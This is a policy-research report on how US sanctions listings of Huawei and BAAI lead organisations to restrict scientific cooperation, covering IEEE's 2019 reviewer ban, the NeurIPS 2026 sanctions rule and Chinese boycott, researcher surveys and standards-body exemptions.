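The best-documented case of over-compliance is that of IEEE, which publishes about 200 journals, in 2019. A few days after the US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List that May, IEEE told its members that Huawei's employees could no longer see others' manuscripts before acceptance. On 28 May it instructed its editors to stop using Huawei's employees as reviewers. *In reversal, science publisher IEEE drops ban on using Huawei scientists* (Mervis, 2019) quotes the phrase "severe legal implications" from the memo to editors. Huawei's employees could stay on editorial boards but could not handle any papers.

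IEEE still allowed them to attend its conferences, present their work, submit papers, vote as members and take part in standards meetings. It reasoned that the regulations restrict activities not generally open to the public, which would include peer review because it is confidential. This reading was reasonable but wrong, because the exclusion for published information covers manuscripts under review. IEEE also had some reason to be nervous after its earlier dispute with the Treasury over papers from Iran.

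Researchers reacted quickly. Haixia Zhang of Peking University resigned from the boards of two IEEE journals and wrote that the message challenged her professional integrity. According to Synced (2019), David Ha, a Google researcher, publicly criticised the ban, and there was a risk of open conflict at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference sponsored by IEEE and due to open on 16 June.

IEEE lifted the ban on 2 June. According to the South China Morning Post, it said the US government had clarified that export controls do not apply to its publication activities. The protests and the clarification came within days of each other, so it is hard to say which mattered more. The protests probably gave IEEE a reason to seek clarification quickly, and the government's answer gave it a legal basis for lifting the ban.

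This case meets every part of the definition because IEEE announced the restriction itself, the activity was lawful, and Huawei's staff had been reviewing papers until the listing. It shows that a listing can cause over-compliance even in a large organisation with legal staff. It has little bearing on AI safety, though, because the ban lasted less than two weeks and applied to engineering journals in general.

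IEEE's rule was also unusually easy to correct because it was written down. People could quote it and object to it, and Commerce could say whether the law required it. But when a professor quietly turns down an invitation from Beijing, nobody can tell the professor that the law allowed them to accept.

### Reports that organisations avoid BAAI

The claim that foreign organisations avoid joint events with BAAI has much weaker support. The early warnings from The Wire China and BAAI were forecasts, not reports of events that anyone had avoided. BAAI was also demanding that Washington reverse the decision, according to Chen.

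Later accounts apparently name no organisation that turned BAAI down because of the listing, and describe no cancelled event. This could mean that few organisations refused, or that they refused privately. An organisation worried about its reputation has little reason to publicise either the invitation or its answer.

The history of the International Dialogues on AI Safety could easily be mistaken for evidence of a withdrawal. The organisers held the March 2024 meeting in Beijing in partnership with BAAI. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* describes how scientists there proposed limits on what AI systems should be allowed to do and presented them to senior Chinese officials. The July 2025 meeting, four months after the listing, had two other Chinese hosts, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to 古 (2025), in *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家*.

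The organisers had already changed partners before the listing, so the apparent loss of a partner may not be a result of it. They worked with the Berggruen Institute for the September 2024 meeting in Venice, according to Tsinghua University's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024). The series moves from city to city, and a meeting in Shanghai would naturally have hosts from Shanghai.

BAAI's own conference, held in Beijing every June, is a better place to check whether guests have stayed away. The 2023 conference focused particularly on AI risks, and its speakers included the safety advocates Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, according to China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference*. Some participants joined online. In 2024, nine months before the listing, speakers came from OpenAI, Meta, DeepMind, Stanford and Berkeley. Synced's *AI Pioneers Gather at BAAI 2024* (2024) reports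 that Aditya Ramesh, who led OpenAI's image and video teams, joined a discussion at the opening ceremony.

The 2025 conference opened on 6 June, ten weeks after the listing, with a speech by the mayor of Beijing (Beijing Daily, *BAAI Conference 2025 Opens, Yin Yong Attends and Delivers Remarks*, 2025). In 2026 the speakers included two American winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. According to BAAI's press release, carried by Barchart (2026), Whitfield Diffie attended in person to discuss security and trust in AI agents, and Andrew Barto also gave a keynote speech. The conference's subjects included AI safety.

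Prominent Americans such as Diffie and Barto still speak at BAAI's conference, but both are late in their careers and probably have less to lose than a young professor who needs federal grants. The 2026 release names no speakers from American AI companies for that year. It mentions Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, only as a past keynote speaker. Synced's article on the 2024 conference named several American AI companies. That difference fits a withdrawal by companies, but it could also mean that BAAI chose to advertise its most famous guests, or that American companies have become warier of China for commercial reasons.

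Neither account lists who spoke in the safety sessions, so a fall in the number of foreign safety researchers could have gone unnoticed. A fair comparison would need the full programmes and have to separate people who travelled to Beijing from those who spoke by video. Even then, a drop in foreign speakers would not show who had declined because of the listing.

One pair of events allows a before-and-after comparison. In 2024 BAAI provided a forum at its conference for LF AI & Data (2024), a branch of the Linux Foundation, an American non-profit that supports open-source software. In June 2025, after the listing, PyTorch Day China (2025) directed people to BAAI's conference page to register and scheduled a keynote by BAAI's chief engineer. PyTorch, which is open-source software for building AI models, also belongs to the Linux Foundation. The foundation thus kept working with BAAI in public.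 It may have found this decision easier than most organisations would, because published open-source code is generally outside the export regulations and the event was about software, not safety.

Avoiding BAAI could do more harm if it led foreign institutes to avoid organisations that include BAAI. According to Tsinghua University, BAAI is one of the founders of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in February 2025 and represents China in exchanges with foreign AI safety institutions. BAAI's listing does not make the association a listed organisation. A foreign institute that avoided the association because of BAAI would be doing more than the law requires, and would lose contact with the association's other founders, including Tsinghua and Peking University.

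### What researchers say about their own caution

Interviews give a better idea of how researchers behave, although they rarely mention a particular listing. In April 2026 Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that he had seen very few collaborations between the United States and China, if any, and that people worried about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. Export law plainly allows open talks about published work, so this worry could lead researchers to withdraw from exchanges that the law permits. However, Ren was describing the people around him and did not name anyone who had refused.

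The article quotes an unnamed computer science professor at a leading public university in the United States who does public research but is very careful in his dealings with colleagues in China, because he is afraid of drawing attention to himself. "Everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side," he said. This is first-hand evidence of caution beyond what the law requires, but it comes from one person, and he did not attribute his caution to the Entity List. Scientists in the article also blamed visa restrictions and the legacy of the China Initiative, the Justice Department's programme against economic espionage.

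The two men spoke shortly after the AI conference NeurIPS had announced and then reversed a ban on papers from many sanctioned Chinese institutions. A Chinese scientist who had previously helped oversee reviewing at NeurIPS told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit papers, for fear of harming their careers in China. Researchers on both sides are therefore cautious, though in response to different governments.

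Researchers in other fields say similar things. The study of the health agency's investigations drew on interviews with 12 scientists. Most had worked with partners in China or planned to, and they were reluctant to start new projects with Chinese institutions or continue existing ones. They came from eight fields, mostly in medicine and the life sciences, so their experience may not carry over to AI. A researcher named Lee, who ran a separate survey on racial profiling, told Diverse: Issues In Higher Education that several respondents were less inclined to work with China or apply for federal grants.

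The largest survey, by Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) in *Caught in the crossfire*, received replies from 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States. An earlier version of the paper, *Caught in the Crossfire (2022)*, covered scientists with tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities. The survey ran from December 2021 to March 2022, according to Xinhua (2023), and the Justice Department ended the China Initiative during that period.

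| Finding | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Felt unwelcome in the United States | Over a third |
| Felt unsafe | 72% |
| Found it harder to recruit top international students than five years earlier | 86% |
| Had considered leaving the United States | 61% |
| Avoided applying for federal grants | 45% |

The first three figures come from *In the aftermath of 'The China Initiative' (2023)*, a news summary of the study, and the last two from a brief by Stanford SCCEI, a research centre on China's economy. The brief also reports that departures of China-born scientists from the United States rose by 75% after the Initiative began in 2018, and that two-thirds of those who left moved to China. This rise suggests that some people acted on their fears, although it may show only that more people left during the period when others reported such fears.

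The results may overstate the effects of the investigations. Xie and Lin chair the data committee of the Asian American Scholar Forum, which represents scholars with a stake in the subject. People affected by the investigations may have been more likely to reply. The pandemic and visa rules could also explain part of the difficulty in recruiting students.

More importantly, the respondents feared federal investigation, and they said so three years before BAAI was listed. These figures do not show how many of them gave up a Chinese partner. The figure on grants is also ambiguous, because a scientist who stops taking federal money escapes the conditions attached to it and is legally freer to work with a listed university. The survey supports the idea that fear changes what scientists do, but it cannot show how much of that change comes from lists.

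Li and colleagues found another sign that political tension makes scientists without Chinese partners more cautious too. Among Asian scientists in the United States, those who had written papers with Chinese co-authors were no more likely to change their research topics than those who had not. Li and colleagues suggest that Asian scientists without such ties may also have expected scrutiny. But the pattern could have other causes, and the study inferred ethnicity from names.

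### When caution is justified

Some withdrawal is sensible. When IEEE ended its ban on Huawei reviewers, it said that its guidance did not cover private discussions with a listed organisation's employees, and advised people to consult a lawyer about them. Much of the value of a technical workshop comes from these discussions. A company has good reason to worry about sending staff who know unpublished training methods to a small closed meeting with BAAI.

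The rules may also change during a project. A professor with an NSF grant who began a two-year study with BAAI today could find that the planned ban forbids the second year. Waiting for the final wording may be better than starting work and abandoning it halfway, especially if a doctoral student's thesis depends on the results.

The government may also be right about BAAI, and a foreign partner usually cannot disprove the military charge. Some safety research, such as detailed work on how to defeat a model's safeguards, could help an opponent. A partner who shares only harmless or public work with a listed institute is being prudent, even where the law would allow more.

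Employers must also consider their staff. If a scientist of Chinese descent attends a workshop with a listed institute and an investigation follows, the scientist may suffer more than the organisation that sent them. Many respondents to the survey by Xie and colleagues already felt unsafe, so a manager could decline an invitation out of concern for employees rather than hostility to China.

These are good reasons to keep private code, unreleased models and confidential methods away from BAAI, but much weaker reasons to refuse an open talk about published work. An organisation can reduce the risk by agreeing on a written agenda, using only public material and telling its staff which subjects to avoid in private conversations. A small charity may still not have time for these precautions.

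The US government could lower the cost of finding out what the law allows. In 2019, IEEE restored Huawei's reviewers after the Commerce Department clarified its rules, while the restrictions on Huawei's purchases stayed in place. Commerce could issue similar guidance on open AI safety workshops and joint papers with listed institutes. This would not remove organisations' fear of donors or investigators, but small organisations would no longer have to pay a lawyer to confirm that a public meeting is legal.

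## The NeurIPS 2026 submission rule and the Chinese boycott

In March 2026 the foundation that runs NeurIPS, one of the world's largest AI conferences, told authors that it could not accept papers from institutions under US sanctions. The rule linked to a government database that listed many more organisations than the law required the foundation to exclude. Chinese scientific societies called for a boycott, and the foundation corrected the rule and apologised four days after publishing it. China's largest scientific federation still kept its countermeasures in place.

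The mistake resembles one made in 2019 by IEEE, another American organisation, which read its legal duties too broadly and barred reviewers from Huawei, but soon lifted the ban. Part of the Chinese response to NeurIPS, however, continued after the rule was corrected, which makes the case a useful example of counter-withdrawal.

### From the handbook to the apology

The NeurIPS Foundation is in California, so American sanctions law binds it even when it holds its main conference abroad, as it does in Sydney in 2026. On 23 March it released a handbook for authors and reviewers. According to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), the handbook said the foundation could not provide services, including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned entities. NeurIPS had not explicitly tied submissions to sanctions compliance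 before. In earlier years it had usually handled such cases one by one, after accepting a paper and before publishing it, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, citing Caixin. Under the new rule, an author from a barred organisation would not get a review.

The China Computer Federation, the professional society for the country's computer scientists, responded on 25 March by asking all of them not to submit papers to NeurIPS, review for it or do other academic work for it. It also threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended conferences and journals unless NeurIPS promptly corrected the rule, according to HK01's *國際學術會議NeurIPS依美國制裁名單禁投稿 多個中國機構反擊*. The threat mattered because the federation's conference grades count in promotions and performance reviews at Chinese universities, as the technology site 雷峰网 explains in *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*.

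The Chinese Association of Automation also called for a boycott on 26 March, but it went further by announcing unconditionally that it would delete NeurIPS from its own list. The China Society of Image and Graphics objected the same day, according to *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* in the state newspaper Global Times.

The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the national federation to which many of these societies belong, condemned NeurIPS on 26 March for bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", as Tang (2026) reported in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*. CAST took practical measures the next day. In its *Statement* (2026), dated 27 March, it stopped accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026 and said it would no longer count papers accepted there as representative achievements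 in applications for its projects.

NeurIPS apologised on X on the same Friday, probably after CAST had acted. A Reuters report in The Standard describes CAST's boycott while the ban still stood, and Global Times places the apology after the boycott. CAST's measures of 27 March were therefore most likely a response to the original rule, not a rejection of the apology.

Some scientists had already withdrawn individually. According to a digest attached to Caixin Global's article, two Tencent researchers, Tu Zhaopeng and Chang Heng, declined senior roles at the conference, and Nan Jiang, an associate professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, declined to review for the first time since 2020. Software wrote the digest, and it is wrong about which sanctions list Huawei is on, so these details may also be wrong. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) also reports that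 some Chinese scientists rejected invitations to help oversee the reviews, but does not name them.

The protest included people outside China whom the rule did not affect. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced on 26 March that she would not review for NeurIPS that year. She said she did not work for a listed institution or hold citizenship of a sanctioned country, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. She welcomed the correction a day later but still objected to American control over academic publishing.

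### The first wording and the present one

The foundation blamed the mistake on poor communication with its lawyers. NeurIPS (2026) wrote that the handbook had linked to a US government tool covering "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than the foundation had to follow. It said it had never meant to exclude more people than the law required.

The tool was the sanctions search of the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control. It covers the SDN list, which names those to whom Americans may not provide services, and the Treasury's other sanctions lists. One of these other lists names Chinese companies that the US government links to the military or to surveillance technology. Americans may not buy shares in these companies, but the listing does not stop anyone from reviewing their papers. Huawei, SenseTime and Megvii are on this list, so an author who searched for them would have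 found a match and could reasonably have concluded that the companies were banned.

Several news reports describe the affected companies incorrectly. Caixin Global's digest says that Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii, the surveillance-camera maker Hikvision and the chipmaker SMIC are on the SDN list. Other reports say the handbook excluded organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Many of the companies are on that list, but the Treasury's search tool does not cover it.

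Reports also differ on the rule's original wording. Global Times, writing after the apology, probably quoted the corrected version as the "original". The clause it quotes bars SDNs and anyone affiliated with them, which matches the current NeurIPS rule. Caixin Global, writing the day before the correction, referred to people representing sanctioned entities in general. The Transmitter confirms that NeurIPS changed the text as well as the link.

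NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* now bars any SDN and anyone NeurIPS reasonably believes "represents or is affiliated with an SDN". NeurIPS will consider papers from institutions the government labels "Non-SDN", the category that includes the investment list. The table compares the two rules.

| Author's organisation | Relevant US list | Handbook of 23 March | Present rule |
|---|---|---|---|
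| Huawei, SMIC, Hikvision, SenseTime, Megvii, CloudWalk | Treasury's investment list | Excluded | Eligible |
| A university, with a Huawei co-author on the paper | None for the university | Apparently excluded | Eligible |
| BAAI, Zhipu AI | Commerce's Entity List | Unclear from the text, but not in the linked database | Eligible |
| About 873 Chinese organisations | SDN list | Excluded | Excluded |

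The row on co-authors follows The Wire China, which read the handbook as also barring the listed organisations' collaborators. Under that reading, the first rule would have been much more damaging, since a professor at an unlisted university could have lost the chance to publish because of one co-author at Huawei.

BAAI's position is the most relevant to safety research. Its March 2025 listing did not place it on the linked page. But the handbook also referred to American "trade restrictions", which usually means export controls, so a cautious BAAI researcher might have thought the ban applied. The correction removed this doubt.

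The figure of 873 comes from Tang and Global Times. Few of these organisations are likely to do AI research, because the Treasury usually lists companies for activities such as trading with Iran or supplying Russia's armed forces. According to The Wire China, NeurIPS said it had meant to apply only a list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups. The SDN list is considerably wider than that, and an AI company could still be added to it. For instance, if the government froze the assets of Shanghai Zhisuan Technology under the trade-secret sanctions of October 2026, NeurIPS would presumably have to refuse the company's papers.

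### What the law required

The law clearly did not require NeurIPS to reject Huawei. It did bar the foundation from providing certain services to SDNs. The present NeurIPS rule says that reviewing, editing or publishing for an SDN "is strictly prohibited", but it is less certain than the rule suggests that the law prohibits ordinary peer review. A lawyer could argue that the Treasury's 2004 decision to let IEEE review and edit papers from embargoed countries also protects a finished paper from a designated company. The counter-argument is that the decision concerned countries, not companies.

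Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the handbook could have said whether NeurIPS had asked the Treasury for exemptions. If the Treasury had refused, NeurIPS would be obeying the law, but if NeurIPS never asked, it might be turning away papers it could lawfully review. NeurIPS defends its policy as consistent with those of IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which makes the policy normal but doesn't show whether the law requires it.

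The word "affiliated" is also unclear. NeurIPS sets no ownership threshold like the Treasury's 50%, so an organiser could apply its rule to a company in which an SDN has a small stake, or to an academic who advises one part-time. 聯合新聞網 reports that a doctoral student in the United States had interned at a Chinese institution that was later put on a sanctions list, and then met "soft restrictions" when looking for work. An organiser who read "affiliated" as loosely as those employers seem to have would exclude people whom the law allows to take part.

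The present text places the Office of Foreign Assets Control in the State Department, although the office belongs to the Treasury. The current NeurIPS handbook repeats the error and sends readers to the "U.S. State Department Guidelines" on who may submit. The error does not change anyone's eligibility, but readers who want to check the rule must first find out which department wrote it.

Some researchers proposed moving the foundation abroad. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, called the first policy "pointless and self-destructive" and thought leaving American jurisdiction would be a natural solution. Roudi also had no objection to moving conferences. Holding the meeting in Australia would not by itself avoid American jurisdiction, because American law would still apply to the foundation, and American reviewers would remain subject to it whichever country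 the organiser chose.

### What stayed in place after the correction

CAST replied to the apology with a second notice. According to 聯合新聞網's *中國科協：不資助學者參加2026年NeurIPS會議*, CAST called its measures clear and appropriate and again refused to pay for anyone to attend NeurIPS 2026. By then, NeurIPS had dropped the restriction CAST had objected to. From that point, the refusal was purely counter-withdrawal, since neither American law nor the conference was keeping CAST's applicants away.

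The second notice also showed how limited the measures were. Scholars who pay their own way or have other funding may attend. CAST said that scholars have a legitimate right to submit papers, and that it would not interfere with their choice or attach any political or moral meaning to it.

For applications to its own projects, CAST set out three rules:

- It accepts NeurIPS papers from 2025 and earlier directly.
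- It does not accept papers from 2026 directly, but their authors may ask the national society for their field to assess them, and CAST will follow the result.
- It will decide later how to treat papers from 2027 onwards.

The notice leaves other institutions free to make their own rules, so a university can still reward a professor for a NeurIPS 2026 paper. Even CAST may recognise such a paper after an assessment. The Wire China's summary, that CAST will not count these papers when it assesses scientists' work, is therefore a little too strong. CAST's first statement had also allowed for evaluation by the national societies, so the second notice was more of a clarification than a retreat.

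The direct loss of travel money may be small, because research grants or employers probably pay for most Chinese researchers who go to conferences abroad, and CAST did not restrict these sources. A doctoral student who was counting on a CAST grant would lose more than a well-funded professor.

The computer federation's position is less clear. It had threatened to delist NeurIPS unless the conference corrected its rule, which NeurIPS did within two days. The federation seems to have said nothing in public since then, either to end its call for a boycott or to carry out the threat. Chinese authors deciding whether to submit in May were therefore welcome at the conference, but their professional society had asked its members to stay away and apparently never told them they could return.

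The Wire China's interviews, published three weeks after the apology, suggest that this mattered. One researcher at a Chinese university was still undecided, partly because his collaborators, who came from different regions, institutions and companies, had different priorities. The scientists who had decided not to submit for the sake of their careers feared that a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" in China. They evidently did not want to rely on CAST's statement that it attached no political meaning to submitting.

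The affair also strengthened the case for Chinese alternatives to NeurIPS. In the two weeks before The Wire China's article, CAST and other national bodies approached the organisers of domestic AI conferences to discuss making those conferences more competitive. A commentary on the People's Daily website said the countermeasures might speed up the building of high-level Chinese conferences and journals. Stronger Chinese conferences could reduce contact more than a one-year boycott, since a scientist who finds a good conference at home has less reason to return to NeurIPS. But the talks are an early step, and Chinese bodies had reasons to build up their own conferences before March 2026.

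Some Chinese participation also appears normal. The 2026 organising committee includes Yisen Wang of Peking University as a tutorial chair, and one of the chairs of the evaluations and datasets track is from the technology company Ant Group. Lijun Wu, a Chinese member of the committee, wrote after the dispute that Chinese researchers could not always tie their future to rules made by others, but he was apparently still working for the conference at the time.

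Tie-Yan Liu, who heads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, is due to give an invited talk in Sydney on 8 December. 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) reviewed past programmes and found that he is the first serving scholar from a mainland Chinese university or research institute to give such a talk on the main stage. It lists five earlier appearances by Chinese scholars or scholars of Chinese descent. The closest precedents are a 2024 talk by Lidong Zhou, who then headed Microsoft Research Asia, and a 2023 invited panel that included Tang Jie of Tsinghua University. Liu's invitation suggests that NeurIPS and Chinese institutions have not broken off relations completely, though a single invitation is little evidence about thousands of authors.

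### Submissions and attendance

NeurIPS received 21,575 papers in its main track in 2025, more than twice the 2020 total, which The Transmitter puts at just under 9,500. In 2025 China overtook the United States in papers presented, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor, according to an analysis by the research-mapping tool AI World, cited in The Wire China. Scott Delman of the Association for Computing Machinery told The Wire China that 40% of the 40,000 articles the society published in 2025 had corresponding authors based in China, double the 2020 level.

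A full boycott would therefore have removed a large part of the NeurIPS programme. This probably helps explain why the foundation corrected its rule so quickly, though the mistake was also easy to fix and the organisers had reason to be embarrassed.

Attendance figures for 2026 do not exist yet, because the conference opens in Sydney on 6 December and ends in Paris and Atlanta on 13 December. The conference's front page does not give the total number of submissions or a breakdown of accepted papers by country. According to the page, places remained in Sydney and Atlanta after authors and people on the waiting list had registered. A shortage of Chinese visitors could explain this, but so could larger halls or demand being split across three venues.

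The submission deadline was in May, well after the correction, so the March rule was no longer excluding Huawei or any other non-SDN author. If the country figures, when they appear, show a fall in Chinese papers, it would mostly reflect decisions made in China for reasons such as loyalty to the federation's call, worry about careers or distrust of the organisers. The fall would not measure how many authors American law kept out, and on its own it would not be good evidence of a boycott.

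A country's share can also fall without anyone withdrawing. If Chinese authors sent 8,000 of the 21,575 papers in 2025 (about 37%) and 9,000 of 30,000 in 2026, their share would drop to 30% even though they had sent 1,000 more papers. (Apart from the 2025 total, these numbers are invented.) Conversely, if a boycott kept Chinese submissions at 8,000 when they would otherwise have reached 11,000, it would have prevented 3,000 submissions without causing a visible fall.

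The comparison therefore has to account for the normal trend, which has been steeply upward. AAAI-26, another large AI conference, received a record number of submissions before the NeurIPS dispute began. If Chinese submissions kept growing at comparable conferences in 2026 but not at NeurIPS, the boycott would be a likely cause. Some of the growth may have little to do with research, though. An analysis mentioned in The Transmitter found invented citations, a sign of machine-written text, in many papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. A sudden change in submissions could partly reflect how easily people can now produce them.

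The August 2026 meeting of IJCAI, an older international AI conference, in Bremen, Germany, suggests how closely Chinese authors follow their professional bodies. The China Computer Federation had downgraded IJCAI from its top category to its second, but Chinese authors still submitted more than 4,000 papers, over 60% of the total, and 541 were accepted. 雷峰网 concludes that the federation's grades may influence authors less than people think.

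This is evidence against assuming that the boycott worked, but the comparison has limits. A paper at a downgraded conference still has some value in a promotion case, whereas the federation asked authors to send nothing to NeurIPS. Authors may also have prepared or submitted their IJCAI papers before they knew of the downgrade. That year, IJCAI introduced a $100 fee for additional papers by the same author, which probably reduced submissions and makes comparison with earlier years harder.

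Visa refusals can reduce conference attendance enough to look like a boycott, even when researchers have written papers, registered and tried to come. China had the most registrations at IJCAI, with 669 against Germany's 667, but the 雷峰网 reporter saw far fewer Chinese participants in the halls than that number suggests. Bo An, a vice-chair of the programme committee, attributed much of this to strict visa officers at the German consulate in Guangzhou, who had refused many applicants.

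The same problem will affect NeurIPS. The 2025 conference was held mainly in San Diego, with a second site in Mexico City, but in 2026 authors will go to Sydney, Paris or Atlanta. A Chinese student who could not get an American visa in 2025 may find an Australian one easier to obtain. Chinese attendance could therefore rise even if the boycott reduced submissions, or visa problems and the loss of CAST's funding could lower it even if submissions grew.

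Counts of papers by country also miss some of the people who withdrew. Nan Jiang, an Illinois professor, and Tan, a scientist in Singapore, both refused to review, but neither would appear in a count of Chinese papers. Reviewers are less visible than authors, but a conference with more than 21,000 submissions needs a very large number of them.

### Safety research at NeurIPS

A smaller Chinese presence would affect AI safety research only if some of the missing papers were about safety or some of the missing people worked on it. National totals don't show this, because they count a paper on image compression the same as one on preventing a model from deceiving its users. A useful count would sort the accepted papers by subject and by the authors' institutions, then compare 2026 with several earlier years. It would also separate papers written entirely in China from those with foreign co-authors,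 because the end of a joint project also ends a working relationship, while a Chinese team's paper may still reach foreign readers through another conference.

Workshops should be counted separately because they are smaller than the main conference and leave more room for discussion, so a missing participant may matter more. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops for 2026, with 48 in Sydney, 28 in Paris and 26 in Atlanta. These totals do not separate safety from other subjects. Many workshops suggested 29 August as the date for contributions, five months after the correction, so Chinese researchers who had skipped the main deadline in May had another chance to take part.

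A safety workshop's location could affect who attends as much as the boycott does. An author from Beijing needs an American visa for a workshop in Atlanta but not for one in Sydney. Satinder Singh, of Google DeepMind and the University of Michigan, is giving an invited talk in Sydney on 9 December about making AI agents behave in line with human values. Someone who missed the meeting could read Singh's published work later, but could not question him after the talk or meet potential co-authors there.

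The corrected rule gave BAAI's researchers the same access to the conference as those at any other institute not on the SDN list, so the institute's American listing did not stop them from submitting a safety paper. But CAST's decision on travel money applied to every scholar who might have asked for it, including those at BAAI.

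## Technical standards: the Huawei precedent and AI

A technical standard is a written set of rules or specifications that many organisations agree to use. Wi-Fi standards, for example, let one company's phone connect to another company's router. An AI standard might define terms, list the steps a company should take to manage risk, or set out a method for testing a model. Laboratories that test for the same danger in different ways can't easily compare results, so agreeing on a method is itself a form of safety cooperation.

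Standards work also provides one of the longest records of how a listing affects cooperation. The US government put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, then spent five years trying to undo the listing's effect on American companies' participation in standards work.

### How a committee writes an AI standard

Two standards organisations in Geneva, ISO and IEC, jointly run the main international committee for AI standards, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Each member country takes part through its national standards body, which for the United States is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). These bodies send experts, many of whom work for companies or universities. A working group of experts drafts each standard, the national bodies comment and vote on it, and ISO and IEC publish it. One such standard is ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), which covers how an organisation should manage its AI systems.

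The IEEE Standards Association is part of the IEEE, the engineering society that briefly barred Huawei's reviewers in 2019. Some of the association's working groups are made up of individuals, and others of companies with one vote each.

In both systems, members have to give technical reasons for their proposals. Suppose a committee is writing a test of whether a model refuses to help make a weapon, and the draft calls for 50 attempts to get a harmful answer. An American engineer wants 500 because her company's unreleased model gave a harmful answer about once in 200 attempts (an invented rate). Such a model would pass without a failure 78% of the time with 50 attempts, but only 8% of the time with 500. Her argument is persuasive, but it relies on unpublished information about a private model, and she has to share it with the whole working group, including any listed members, because all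 members discuss the same draft. If her company's lawyers object, she can only keep the reason to herself or stay away.

### The Huawei listing and its effect on meetings

Huawei was hard to avoid because it belonged to more than 400 standards organisations, industry alliances and open-source communities and had submitted more than 5,000 standards proposals in the previous year, according to China Daily's summary of the company's annual report. The law firm Gesmer Updegrove wrote that more than 400 standards organisations had to decide whether Huawei could keep participating. That number is probably too high if it comes from the same report, which also counted alliances and open-source groups.

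Standards organisations reached different decisions about Huawei. PCI-SIG, which specifies how components connect inside a computer, suspended the company's membership. *Standards bodies ask for clarity on Huawei interactions* (Hill, 2019) quotes a letter in which more than two dozen American standards groups told the Commerce Department that other organisations had restricted Huawei to non-technical activities. The groups warned that shutting out large companies could lead to competing standards, and that future work might move to bodies outside the United States.

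ANSI disagreed that the law had changed anything for open standards work. Its president, S. Joe Bhatia, argued that information shared in an ISO committee counts as public at every stage, because nobody there has to keep it confidential. He based this on sanctions guidance that the Treasury had given ANSI in 2012 and 2015. He also warned that other countries were eager to take over American leadership roles in JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42.

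Commerce had made the position less clear, issuing three versions of it in thirteen months. Six days after the listing took effect, it issued a temporary licence that allowed work with Huawei "as necessary for the development of 5G standards" in a recognised international body. Companies could reasonably conclude that standards work on anything else was forbidden. In August 2019 the department removed that permission because it thought the existing rules already allowed the work, and it posted guidance online. It withdrew the guidance in June 2020, when it issued a formal exemption.

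*How U.S. Businesses View China's Growing Influence in Tech Standards* (Feldgoise and Sheehan, 2021) reports that many American companies stopped taking part in working groups where Huawei's representatives were active. Leaving an open ISO committee was over-compliance if ANSI was right, but companies that left consortia with confidential technical documents may simply have been obeying the rule.

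### The exemptions of 2020, 2022 and 2024

The first exemption, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020), applied only to Huawei and its 114 listed affiliates. It allowed companies to share low-level technology in a "standards organization", defined as a voluntary consensus standards body under an existing government circular. The U.S. Department of Commerce said the aim was to ensure that the listing did not stop American companies from contributing to standards. Most commenters on the rule said they were still uncertain, because other listed companies might attend the same meetings.

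The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022) extended the exemption to everyone on the list. It also replaced the definition of permitted bodies with a definition of permitted activity. But the exemption lifted only the licence requirements that came from the main Entity List provision, and since June 2020 the Bureau had added over 400 organisations under other provisions. An American engineer at a standards meeting would still have needed to know which provision applied to each listed organisation there.

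The July 2024 rule in the Federal Register dealt with this by excluding standards work that meets certain conditions from the export regulations. The table compares the three versions.

| Rule | Who may receive the information | What companies may share | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Huawei and its listed affiliates | Technology that is not on the main control list, or is on it only for anti-terrorism reasons | Developing or revising a standard in a voluntary consensus body |
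| September 2022 | Organisations on the Entity List under its main provision | The same, plus software at that level and some cryptography | Developing, adopting or applying a voluntary standard meant for publication |
| July 2024 | Also organisations under the other end-user controls, such as military end users | As in 2022 | Also work on published standards and on mandatory ones |

The 2024 rule accidentally altered the wording of recent changes to the Entity List. A week later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations; Corrections* (2024) corrected the error, which did not concern the exemption itself.

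The Bureau justified the exemption on national security grounds in 2022 and again in 2024. It concluded that losing American participation and leadership in standards was a greater threat than letting listed organisations see some low-level technology. In 2024 it added that standards bodies had begun to see the United States as a less than ideal place to meet. The case is a limited precedent for AI safety because cooperation with China was not among the Bureau's aims, and because the exemption followed years of pressure from an industry that could point to lost commercial influence. People who want to hold a safety workshop with BAAI have no comparable industry behind them.

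### How far participation fell and recovered

The evidence that participation fell comes mostly from statements by the people involved. The Bureau's rules contain no count of the companies that left or the meetings they missed. Industry groups wanted looser controls, so they had an interest in describing the damage as serious. Feldgoise and Sheehan report that of 15 private-sector organisations, mostly industry associations, that commented on a government study of Chinese influence in standards, ten thought the 2020 exemption insufficient. Twelve wanted the government to subsidise companies' participation. By one estimate, a single engineer's standards work costs $300,000 a year, so some companies may have stayed away mainly to save money.

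The Bureau's agreement with the industry is stronger evidence, because the Bureau had listed Huawei and had little reason to admit that its rules were keeping American companies out of standards work. It admitted this in 2022 and again in 2024.

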